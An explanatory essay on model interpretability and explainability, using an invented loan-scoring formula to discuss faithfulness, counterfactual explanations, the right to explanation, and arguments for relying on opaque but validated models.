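# Explaining how a model reaches its output, and whether deployment requires it

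## What it means to explain a model's output

An analytic model turns information about a case into an output people can act on, such as a credit score, an estimate of a patient's risk or a forecast. Explaining an output means telling a person, in terms they can follow, how the model got from the inputs to the output. With many models now in use, even the people who built them cannot explain an output just by reading the model. Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want an explanation before anyone relies on the output. Others reply that people rely on many systems they do not understand, and that proof of reliability is enough.

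### Models, training and testing

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function that produces a prediction from an input, given a set of parameters. The parameters are numbers inside the function that a developer sets by fitting the function to earlier data. By this definition, Newton's law of gravity and a neural network (many simple calculations linked together, with up to billions of parameters) are both models and differ mainly in size.

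A small invented loan model can stand for the rest. It takes three facts about an applicant, each with the value 1 if true and 0 if false: A is sufficient income, B is low debt and C is a stable job. The model computes

Score = 20 + 30A + 10B + 20AB + 10C

and the bank grants a loan at 70 or more. The term 20AB adds points only when income is sufficient and debt is low at the same time. Low debt is therefore worth 10 points to an applicant without sufficient income and 30 points to an applicant with it. Now take an applicant with sufficient income and a stable job but too much debt, so that A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. The score is 20 + 30 + 0 + 0 + 10 = 60, and the bank refuses the loan.

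Developers rarely choose such numbers by hand. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) describes the usual method. The developer collects past cases with known outcomes, here former borrowers and whether they repaid, then picks a family of functions and an error measure, such as the square of the difference between the model's output and the true outcome. A computer searches for the parameter values that minimise the total error on these training cases. The search doesn't favour functions that people can understand unless the developer restricts the family to such functions.

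A small error on the training cases does little to show that a model will work on new ones, because a flexible function can fit cases without capturing any pattern that holds beyond them. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which a standard image network easily fitted randomly assigned labels. Developers therefore set some cases aside before training and measure the model's error on them. This is the simplest form of validation, which means checking a model's outputs against known outcomes before and during use. Deployment begins when the outputs start to influence real decisions.

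Held-out cases normally come from the same source as the training cases, but the cases a deployed model is used on may not. This difference is called distribution shift. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes several ways it can arise. Products and tastes change. People learn to raise their credit scores, for example by asking for a higher credit limit, without becoming better able to repay. Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Lipton's example is a model studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that kept those patients alive. Testing the model on held-out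 patients from the same records could not have exposed the problem, because those with asthma had also received the aggressive treatment.

### Where opacity comes from

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, restates three reasons for this that the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016: the developer may conceal how the model works, the person examining it may lack technical training, or the model may be optimised over too many variables for human reasoning to follow.

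The mismatch is the hardest to remove. Someone may know exactly what each part of a neural network does and still be unable to trace the whole. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) attributes this to the large number of connections and weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that the training process is also hard to understand, so a developer may be unable to say why it ended with this function and not another.

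Secrecy can make even a trivial formula opaque. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) examines the two reasons companies and agencies usually give for withholding their models: trade secrets, and the fear that applicants will "game" the system to get good outcomes they do not deserve. The two legal scholars accept that either reason can be genuine, but argue that both can also hide bias or poor work from the public. They also argue that disclosure can be partial. A lender, for example, could publish its error rates for different groups of applicants without revealing the formula. They think writers on the subject overstate technical opacity, since a developer can disclose a good deal about the training data and design of even the most inscrutable model.

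A model's opacity also depends on who is looking at it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) treats opacity as a continuous spectrum on which the same model can sit at different points for readers with different background knowledge. The right remedy depends on the cause of the opacity. Publication ends secrecy, but most readers would understand a model no better if a court ordered a company to hand over its billion weights. Teaching helps a loan officer who has never seen a regression formula, but it does little for an engineer trying to understand a large network.

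### Readable models and after-the-fact explanations

A developer can get an explanation in two broad ways. One is to build a readable model, simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation. The other is to build an opaque model and later apply a separate method that produces an after-the-fact explanation. Researchers usually call a readable model "interpretable" or "glass-box" and an after-the-fact explanation "post hoc".

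Guidotti and colleagues list the types of model that the field generally accepts as readable. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, each on one input, that ends in an answer. A rule list is a series of if-then statements. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The loan formula is close to a linear model, with one extra term for the combination of income and debt.

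Not every model in such a family is transparent, however. In the strictest sense Lipton distinguishes, a model is transparent if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan formula easily meets this standard, but a tree with thousands of branches does not, and Lipton observes that it may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. In a weaker sense, a model is transparent if each part has an intuitive meaning. Those meanings can mislead, because the weight on one input depends on which other inputs the developer included. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. A reader who took a positive weight at face value could conclude that vaccines cause flu.

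An after-the-fact explanation can be a set of similar past cases, a sentence generated by a second model, or a picture of what a network responds to. Two other kinds, feature attribution and counterfactual explanation, matter most for decisions about people. Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for one output. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. After-the-fact explanations are attractive because, as Lipton notes, developers give up no predictive performance to get them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers them a mistake where the stakes are high, and urges developers to build readable models from the start. A later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), says that review papers have "universally failed" to distinguish explaining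 a model afterward from building a readable one.

From here on, we treat the loan formula as hidden. The applicant and the loan officer see only the three inputs, the score and the threshold of 70, so any explanation has to come from entering inputs and observing the scores. Because we invented the model, we can check the explanation against the formula, which we couldn't do with a real opaque model.

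Explanations also differ in how much they cover. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call an explanation global if it conveys the patterns in a model as a whole, and local if it gives the reasons for one decision, such as the rejection of a particular loan. The hidden loan model is easy to explain globally because its three yes-or-no inputs allow only eight kinds of applicant. Anyone who tries all eight will find that the bank grants the loan exactly when income is sufficient and debt is low. Because this rule reproduces every decision, Guidotti and colleagues would say that it has high fidelity, meaning that it imitates the model well. Fidelity is different from accuracy, which is how well the model predicts who repays. An explanation can match every decision and still misdescribe the calculation, as this rule does by leaving out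 the stable job, which the formula counts for 10 points.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and they illustrate the difference with an imagined case. A model classifies texts, and a second system explains each output with a heat map that colours the words that supposedly mattered. The second system colours random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the heat maps will make better decisions than people without them, because a sensible-looking map is a sign that the output is correct. The maps are therefore useful, and plausible when the model is right, but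 they are unfaithful by design because the colouring has nothing to do with how the model calculated its output.

Neither a user's approval nor a user's improved performance can therefore establish that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that such tests should not involve human judgement at all, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Convincing but unfaithful explanations are dangerous, most clearly in court, where a judge may give weight to reasons that played no part in the prediction that a defendant will reoffend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue largely for this reason.

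Explanations of complex models probably can't be perfectly faithful, since an explanation short enough to read has to leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this and ask for a graded measure, so that a tester could call a method faithful enough for some tasks or regions of inputs and not for others.

### Who wants an explanation

At least four people may ask why the loan model gave 60, and the same answer will not serve them all.

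The developer wants to find faults. Ward writes in *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, that developers mostly need explanations of the whole model, which can reveal gaps in the training data or conditions under which the model performs badly. They use explanations of single outputs mainly for unusual cases. The validator, who may work for the bank's risk department or for a regulator, usually did not build the model but has to judge whether it is fit for use. To do this, the validator can compare an explanation with existing knowledge of the field. For example, a validator who learned that the loan model counts low debt in an applicant's favour only if their income is sufficient could check whether past repayments support this.

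The user is the loan officer or doctor who receives the output and must decide what to do with it. Gunning's (2017) slides for an American defence research programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list questions such a person has, including "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?" The second question is especially important because users may accept an output that is wrong, which is called overreliance. An explanation is valuable to them only if it helps them tell good outputs from bad ones.

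The person affected has no part in running the model and wants to know about one decision. Burkart and Huber remark that hardly anyone asks why a bank approved a loan, but people do ask why it refused one. A refused applicant may want recourse, which means knowing what to change to get a better decision next time, or contestability, which means having enough information to demand that the bank revoke its decision. Advice to pay off some debt offers recourse. If the applicant's debt was already low and the bank had mistakenly recorded it as high, the advice helps only if it reveals that error. Lipton suggests that an explanation used to contest a decision must rest on claims that someone could show to be false, and must come with a way to change the decision if they are.

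### History

Computer explanations are older than the opaque models that now prompt the demand for them. In the 1970s researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) to advise physicians on infections. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, traces its explanations to a debugging command that displayed the current rule. By the mid-1970s a physician could type WHY when the program asked a question, and HOW to learn where an earlier conclusion came from. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes an example in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The reply to WHY is a rule in English: given three laboratory findings already established, an infection from outside the hospital would be strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8,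 for a certain family of bacteria. The program could answer because it kept a record of every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried, so the explanations were faithful to the rules. But they gave no reason to believe the rules. One rule connected living in California's San Joaquin Valley with a type of infection, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) points out that MYCIN contained nothing about why that connection holds. In a later survey by the project, 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a computer consultant.

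Models learned from data have no such rules to print, and their success in the 2010s revived interest in explanation. DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, planned a programme on explainable AI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha give its aim as systems that end users can understand and "appropriately" trust, which allows for distrusting a system that deserves it. Lipton found in 2016 that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the word, and that their reasons for wanting interpretability sometimes conflicted. A year later Doshi-Velez and Kim defined it as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", but conceded that most evaluations still relied on knowing it when one sees it. They proposed three kinds of test: experts doing the real task with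 the explanations, lay people doing a simplified task, and a formal stand-in, such as the size of a decision tree, that needs no human subjects. They consider the stand-in most appropriate once experiments on people have validated the kind of model in question, but also allow it when a method is not yet mature or experiments on people would be unethical. Researchers still don't agree on terms. Sokol and Flach count 17 common ones for roughly the same idea. Burkart and Huber report that "interpretability" usually means understanding how a model works as a whole, and "explainability" means accounting for the outputs of a model that nobody can understand. Gambhir and colleagues instead reserve "explainability" for connecting a model to what scientists already know about its subject, and describe the quality of the field's definitions as an open question in 2026.

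## The argument that a model must be explained before it is used

People who call for explanations want them for different purposes. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists what advocates hope for: more autonomy for the people a model judges, a way for them to navigate the rules that govern their lives, help in recognising when to contest a decision, and direct oversight of the model. The case for explaining a model before using it is therefore several arguments, four of which recur in the literature. An explanation that satisfies one may be useless for another.

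### Testing cannot cover every condition

For a complex task, nobody can list every situation in which a model might fail, so a test covers only the situations that somebody thought of or had data on. A tester can try the loan formula on all eight kinds of applicant, but a model with 50 yes-or-no inputs would have more than a quadrillion possible combinations. People who know how a model works can foresee failures in situations they have not tested. Proponents of this argument conclude that where a failure would do serious harm, somebody should understand the model before anyone relies on it.

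Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for explanation to incompleteness in the way people have specified the problem. Developers often can't express everything people want from a model as a quantity that a computer could optimise and test for. A lender wants a fair model, but no formula captures every kind of unfairness. A clinical system may aim at lower cholesterol and ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment. An explanation lets a person compare the model's reasoning with requirements that nobody managed to write down. Incompleteness is different from uncertainty, which engineers can measure and allow for, as when they are unsure where a missile is, but they can't do this for a requirement that no one has thought to state.

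Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a system needs no explanation if its bad results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem well enough, and validated it enough in real applications, to trust the system's output even though it is sometimes wrong. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. A mistake in collision avoidance can kill, so on their account high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation. But a new model has not yet had the real use that the second exemption requires, so its developer would first have to run it in a trial where people could catch its mistakes.

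The main objection is that testers can rely on statistics instead of a list of situations. If the test cases are numerous enough and come from the same distribution as the cases in use, the error rate on them is a reliable estimate of the future error rate, whatever happens inside the model. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that on this approach opacity has no bearing on whether a model is reliable, but also that models often do well in testing and then fail in the real world, because the distribution has changed or because the model exploited confounding information. The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a lower risk is an example, and a doctor who read how it treated asthma could have spotted the fault. Some philosophers they cite still regard explanations as only a sanity check, and think it more efficient to prepare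 the data better or to use software that flags cases unlike the training data. Such software would not have flagged the asthma patients, because they looked just like the patients in the records. The argument from testing therefore survives in the modest form that Doshi-Velez and Kim give it, which is that explanation is one way of finding faults nobody thought to test for.

### People need explanations to plan and to defend their interests

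A model can work exactly as its developer intended and still leave the people it is used to judge helpless. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, responds to this concern by defending a moral right to explanations. The right protects people's interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which includes the abilities to have a say in what the rules are, to adjust one's behaviour to them, and to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. Vredenburgh argues that institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and that hold power over their prospects, such as courts, welfare agencies and many employers and lenders, are fair and legitimate only if people can exercise these abilities. Because people usually cannot do so without explanations, decision-makers owe them explanations as a matter of right, provided the burden is tolerable to everyone concerned.

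Kyle Behm's case shows why Vredenburgh thinks evidence of unfairness alone is not enough. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for. All the employers used personality tests, and all of them rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. One piece of evidence was enough for this family, but most applicants do not have a lawyer in the family and would not have seen why the score mattered. Vredenburgh argues that to contest a rejection, a person needs to know why the employer thinks the test is relevant to the job.

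For Vredenburgh, the right covers a high-level description of the rules, the reasons for them, and general facts about what causes the results they reward, such as what helps people repay loans, but not the model's full calculation. Experts similar to welfare caseworkers would help people use this information for free. Robodebt, an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, shows how useful a general description can be. The system spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, recipients could correct mistakes without knowing the details of how the system had arrived at their own notice.

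Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that even thorough validation would not make explanation unnecessary. Suppose a hiring model is reliable and fair, and applicants can have its decisions checked. An applicant who cannot find out what the model bases its decisions on still does not know whether to look for better references or take another course, and better testing would not help them decide. Vaassen also points out that people need this information before they apply, so an explanation sent with the rejection letter comes too late for planning.

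Vredenburgh's hardest problem is that an explanation simple enough for most people may leave out what mattered, while an accurate one may be too complicated to use. Tailoring explanations to each person would burden decision-makers too much. Vredenburgh proposes combining high-level rules with expert help. For opaque models, the rules would come from a simpler imitation of the model, so this solution is only as good as the imitation. Vredenburgh accepts, for the sake of argument, that some decision processes can be described only by abstract and somewhat inaccurate rules. What the right to explanation then requires depends on what the institution distributes. If the stakes are high and it distributes harms or entitlements, the right forbids opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. If it distributes benefits, such as jobs, a vaguer explanation can be enough as long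 as it leaves applicants equally well placed to compete.

### Public power must justify itself to those it governs

Most of the debate concerns explanations for the person a decision affects. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, notes that some scholars have criticised this focus and emphasised explanations for the public instead. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives a philosophical argument for the public's claim to explanations. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution functions. Agencies that allocate welfare with a model govern in this sense, as do companies that police speech online. Lazar argues that good results are not enough to justify such power. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the right to use it, which Lazar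 grounds in authorisation by the people they govern.

The next premise is that legitimacy and authority cannot exist in secret. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter, and neither of you can establish that the stranger is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town failed to give the constables authority. He uses such cases to derive a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. They can do that only if the powerful can explain how they make decisions.

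Because the duty is owed mainly to the political community, it doesn't require officials to explain every decision, but they must be able to give an explanation on request. They may give it privately to elected representatives if making it public would let people game the system or help an enemy. The explanation should cover which rules the system applies, what data it learned from, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the input would reverse the result, and who authorised its use. Lazar says that a technical account of how an inscrutable model works is not essential. In Robodebt, for example, the averaging rule was as simple as the loan formula, but the public didn't know that the government was using a rule it had no right to apply.

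Lazar considers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has features that government often lacks. Researchers can measure a treatment's success in randomised trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. When a judge detains a defendant because a model predicts another arrest, nobody can check what the defendant would have done if released. Lazar adds that even a wise and kind dictator is objectionable, because people have an interest in governing themselves. The reply is convincing for bail and policing, but it leaves a much stronger case for tolerating opacity where an agency can measure results well and has earned the public's trust.

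### Nobody can answer for a decision they cannot account for

In 2009, Washington, D.C., tried to improve its schools by introducing IMPACT, a complex and proprietary model that scored teachers and helped determine which ones the city fired. Dismissed teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh recounts that Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. Her question suggests the argument that anyone who makes a serious decision about another person must be able to give reasons for it. An official who relies on an opaque score can say only that the score was low. Nobody can then answer for the decision, so officials should not base serious decisions on such scores.

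Legal practice supports the first premise. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four purposes of giving reasons in law. Giving reasons leads to better and more just decisions, because people take more care over a decision they expect to defend. It supports due process, since a person who knows the reasons can rebut them. It respects both parties as agents capable of reasoning. It strengthens the decision-maker's authority, because people more readily accept decisions that come with reasons.

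The same paper contains the most serious objection to using machine explanations for these purposes. Giving reasons works largely through its effect on a human decision-maker, but a model computes its output the same way whether or not a second program will later explain it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations generated for end users fail at or are unsuited to the first three purposes and excel only at the fourth. An explanation that makes a decision easier to accept without making it better is a means of manipulation, and they warn that it could do its recipients more harm than good. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* supports part of this objection, arguing that the output of explanation tools fits no major philosophical account of acting for a reason.

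This objection shows only that a program cannot answer for a decision on an official's behalf, so the demand that someone answer for it remains. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) suggests what the official could say instead. It distinguishes the reasons that moved a decision-maker from the reasons that favour the decision, and argues that a justification needs only the latter. A bank manager might defend refusing an applicant by showing that the bank validated the model, that the inputs are relevant and lawful, and that the applicant's record is correct. The paper concludes that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. But much of this defence concerns the bank's policy of using the model, and an applicant may accept that policy and still believe that the bank got their case wrong.

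### Justification, recourse and contestability

Huang and Grote separate three purposes that the phrase "right to explanation" tends to merge. One, justification, concerns whether it is defensible to use a model at all, for everyone it will be used to judge. Its epistemic side is reliability, and its moral side includes fairness and legitimacy. Developers and the institutions that use their models bear the burden of justification. Experts check the justification, and the public is entitled to an assurance that they have done so properly.

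Recourse and contestability both concern one person and one decision. A person seeking recourse looks to the next decision and assumes the present one was sound. Someone contesting a decision suspects an error, so the relationship is adversarial and the person affected has to find the error. Huang and Grote set a fairly low standard for the information that person needs. It must show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, but need not prove the decision wrong.

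Achieving one of these purposes doesn't achieve the others. Suppose the bank proves that its loan model predicts repayment well. That may justify using the model, but a refused applicant still doesn't know what to change or whether the bank had the right facts. If the bank tells the applicant that low debt would have raised the score from 60 to 90, the applicant has recourse, but nobody has learned whether the model is fair. If the applicant then proves that the bank recorded the debt wrongly, the refusal loses its basis, but the model may still be sound. Likewise, a model can perform equally well for every group and still refuse a particular person because of race.

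Useful advice on recourse names something a person can change, such as debt or experience, whereas contesting a decision as discriminatory usually involves evidence about something the person cannot easily change, such as race or age. Huang and Grote conclude that one counterfactual explanation cannot be expected to serve both purposes.

### Errors that a counterfactual explanation misses

Huang and Grote test counterfactual explanations on several kinds of error and are pessimistic about using them to contest decisions, even though they are easy to produce and read. Apart from Behm's, the cases they work through in detail are invented, so their analysis shows how an explanation can fail but not how often.

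The clearest failure of counterfactual explanations involves wrong data. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt relative to her income. If the bank told her that a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure would have brought approval, she would notice the mistake, because she knows hers is already below it. But a model usually offers many routes to approval, and the bank may tell her about a different one. The loan formula's counterfactual would expose a false debt record because the formula has only one route for an applicant with sufficient income, but a counterfactual from a model with hundreds of inputs might not. Huang and Grote recommend the simpler remedy of showing applicants the data on file and asking whether the data are correct.

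A second kind of error occurs when a sound general pattern does not fit the person. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and according to the counterfactual explanation, he would not be if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and people with thalassemia tend to have too much iron. The explanation reveals the faulty step, but only someone who knows a good deal about diet, anaemia and thalassemia would recognise the mistake.

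Counterfactuals help most in cases of discrimination, provided the person receives the right one. "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough to demand a review. However, a model might reject a candidate who differed only in race, reject one who differed only in sex, and accept one who differed in both. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires checking combinations of characteristics, and ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,023 of them. An institution that wants to hide discrimination can also choose a true counterfactual that doesn't reveal it. Even the right counterfactual would not have been enough for Behm, who also had to show that his illness explained the score and did not affect his work.

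Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with a caseworker's help. The number is limited because unlimited questions could allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer private data. The proposal gives people more control but loses much of the ease that made counterfactuals attractive.

### Criticism of a right to explanation

Some philosophers think the search for a right to explanation is a mistake. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, raises three difficulties. First, an explanation should identify what made a difference to the decision, and this information may not be available for complex models. Second, the information often would not be enough. An applicant who learns that a short loan history led to a refusal may want to know whether the lender treats a long history as a sign of responsible borrowing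 or merely of wealth. The applicant is then asking for a reason, and Taylor thinks that asking an automated system for its reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained. Third, a serious right to explanation would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced.

The point about reasons is weaker against Vredenburgh, who wants reasons from the institution that chose the rule. Taylor anticipates this demand, replying that companies often hide those reasons too, and recommends judging models by their outcomes. On this approach, a system that consistently favours the rich gives enough reason to act, however it works internally. Taylor admits it is unclear how well this would protect individual autonomy.

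Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on what citizens owe one another in public justification, and a right to a general account of a whole decision system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what its defenders want. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies in other areas. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Aisha's case partly supports their view, since the best remedy there was a look at her file. But whether such cases are rare depends on how often institutions make certain kinds of errors, which philosophical argument cannot settle.

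Grote and Paulo (2025), in *A Minimalist Account of the Right To Explanation*, doubt that lay people could use the explanations they received. As Huang and Grote summarise the argument, interpreting an explanation correctly takes both statistical skill and knowledge of the field. Grote and Paulo prefer a medical model, in which independent institutions establish that a model is safe, much as patients rely on others to test drugs. Huang and Grote object that this solution, like Taylor's, gives individuals no role. It also misses single false records, because an audit of outcomes finds only patterns across many people.

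### Which arguments bear on deployment

The argument from testing applies directly to the decision to deploy. Under this argument, developers or validators must understand a model well enough to foresee its failures. The argument is weaker where mistakes are harmless or long use has already shown the model to be reliable. It does not entitle a refused applicant to an explanation, because engineers can use their understanding to prevent failures without sharing it with the public.

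Lazar's argument also sets a condition on deployment, but the condition applies only to those who govern and covers the whole decision system. An agency could meet it with an opaque model if it disclosed the rules, data, checks and chain of authorisation, but would fail to meet it if it used a readable formula and kept that formula secret from the public and its representatives.

Vredenburgh's right to explanation applies both before and after a decision. People need to know the rules in advance to plan, so a model that distributes harms or entitlements should not be used if nobody can tell people how to comply. The part of the right that concerns correcting mistakes applies only after an institution has made a decision, as does most of the argument about answering for decisions. A refused applicant is owed a correct record, relevant reasons and an official who can reverse the refusal. An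 institution has to arrange for these before it deploys a model, but it can provide many of them even if it cannot explain how the model works.

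## The comparison with other systems people use without understanding

Patients take drugs without knowing the chemistry, passengers board airliners without knowing how the flight computers work, and both follow experts whose reasoning they could not check. Opponents of a general requirement to explain models argue that people are justified in relying on these things because there is evidence that the drug, aircraft or expert performs reliably, and institutions check that evidence. An opaque model can have the same kind of evidence and institutions behind it, they argue, so people can be justified in relying on it without an explanation of how it works.

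The conclusion concerns only whether an output deserves belief, not recourse or contestability. Some opponents go further and question the demand for interpretability itself. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, summarises a paper of the same name by the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who disputes that machine learning's black box problem is as important as people usually claim. Krishnan argues that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so they do little to help solve the problems that prompted the demand. On this view, someone worried about discrimination does better to test the outputs for it than to ask for an interpretable model.

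### Relying on experts

The argument has a philosophical basis in Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which considers a layperson who has no evidence for a claim but has good reasons to believe that an expert does. Hardwig argues that the layperson's belief is rational, even if the layperson could not understand the expert's evidence. Otherwise most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and increasingly so as the society's knowledge grew. Reading up on the subject and then judging alone is not a good alternative, because a beginner's judgement is usually worse than the expert's.

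Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors that reported 47 events involving short-lived "charmed" particles. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper, and none of them could have done the experiment alone.

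Hardwig also requires that a chain of trust end with someone who has the evidence. Suppose a loan officer trusts an opaque model because the bank's validator vouches for it. The validator knows how often the model was right about past borrowers, but may not know why it predicts that this applicant will default. Whether the chain meets this requirement depends on what counts as evidence. A defender of opaque models can say that a good track record is evidence that the next output is correct. A critic can reply that Hardwig's expert has investigated the question and could judge a layperson's objection to the answer, which the validator cannot do.

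Hardwig also lists good reasons for refusing to defer to an expert, who may have an interest in the outcome, be lying, or be covering for colleagues. The same suspicions apply to a company that measures the error rate of a model it sells, so the argument from reliability holds only if someone independent checks that rate.

One might still hope that a patient expert could explain anything to a willing listener. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, use a formal model to show why this can fail even when both sides are honest, motivated and able to communicate perfectly. They treat an explanation as a path from something the listener already knows to the new idea. The explainer has a network of N concepts, K of which the listener shares, but doesn't know which ones. The explainer tries concepts one at a time until a shared one turns up. In the simplest case,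 where every concept connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is

N / (K + 1)

If the two sides share 9 of 1,000 concepts, the explainer needs 100 attempts on average, compared with 10 if they share 99. Each failure gives both sides reason to think they have less in common than they hoped, so they may rationally give up before finding a connection that exists. Truong and colleagues call trust an inferior substitute for explanation, because people who merely trust a result cannot adapt it to new circumstances or pass it on properly. They also warn that language models can produce convincing but spurious explanations, which may lead people to stop asking for real ones.

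### Justification by reliability

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the argument to medicine. They defend "computational reliabilism", the view that people are justified in believing a system's result if it comes from a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, an imaginary system calculates chemotherapy doses, and medical staff can be justified in believing that a dose is right because the system is reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculation.

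The view depends on good evidence that a system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. These indicators don't require anyone to trace an output through the model. Developers can compare the system's results with known solutions and experimental data. They can vary the model to see whether a result reflects its core features or only a poor simplification. They can look at the past successes and failures of similar methods. Experts in the field can also judge the system and its results.

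Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools cannot remove opacity. If a second program explains the first, a doctor needs some reason to believe that the explanation is correct. If the second program is also opaque, the same problem arises for it. This is a good objection to accepting after-the-fact explanations without checking them, but a tester can check them against the model's behaviour, much as a validator checks the model against outcomes. The objection also does not apply to readable models, which need no second program. Durán and Jongsma reply that using only readable models might defeat the purpose of using AI at all, but this assumes that readable models would perform worse.

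They say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable, and leave the relation between the two for another occasion. So even a leading defence of opaque models may require some insight into how those models work.

They also say, more firmly, that a justified belief does not by itself justify an action. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) focus on this gap between justified belief and justified action in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*,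 and still see reasons for fear. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma discuss reliability as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

### Drugs without a known mechanism

Drugs are the argument's best examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone discovered how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. But such drugs are a minority. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané et al., 2012) cites estimates that 7 percent of approved drugs have no known primary target in the body and that up to 18 percent lack a well-defined mechanism of action.

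A company can legally sell a new drug in the United States without explaining why it works. Since 1962, the company has had to provide substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug is effective, as well as evidence that it is safe. It must also tell the regulator what the drug contains and how it will manufacture it.

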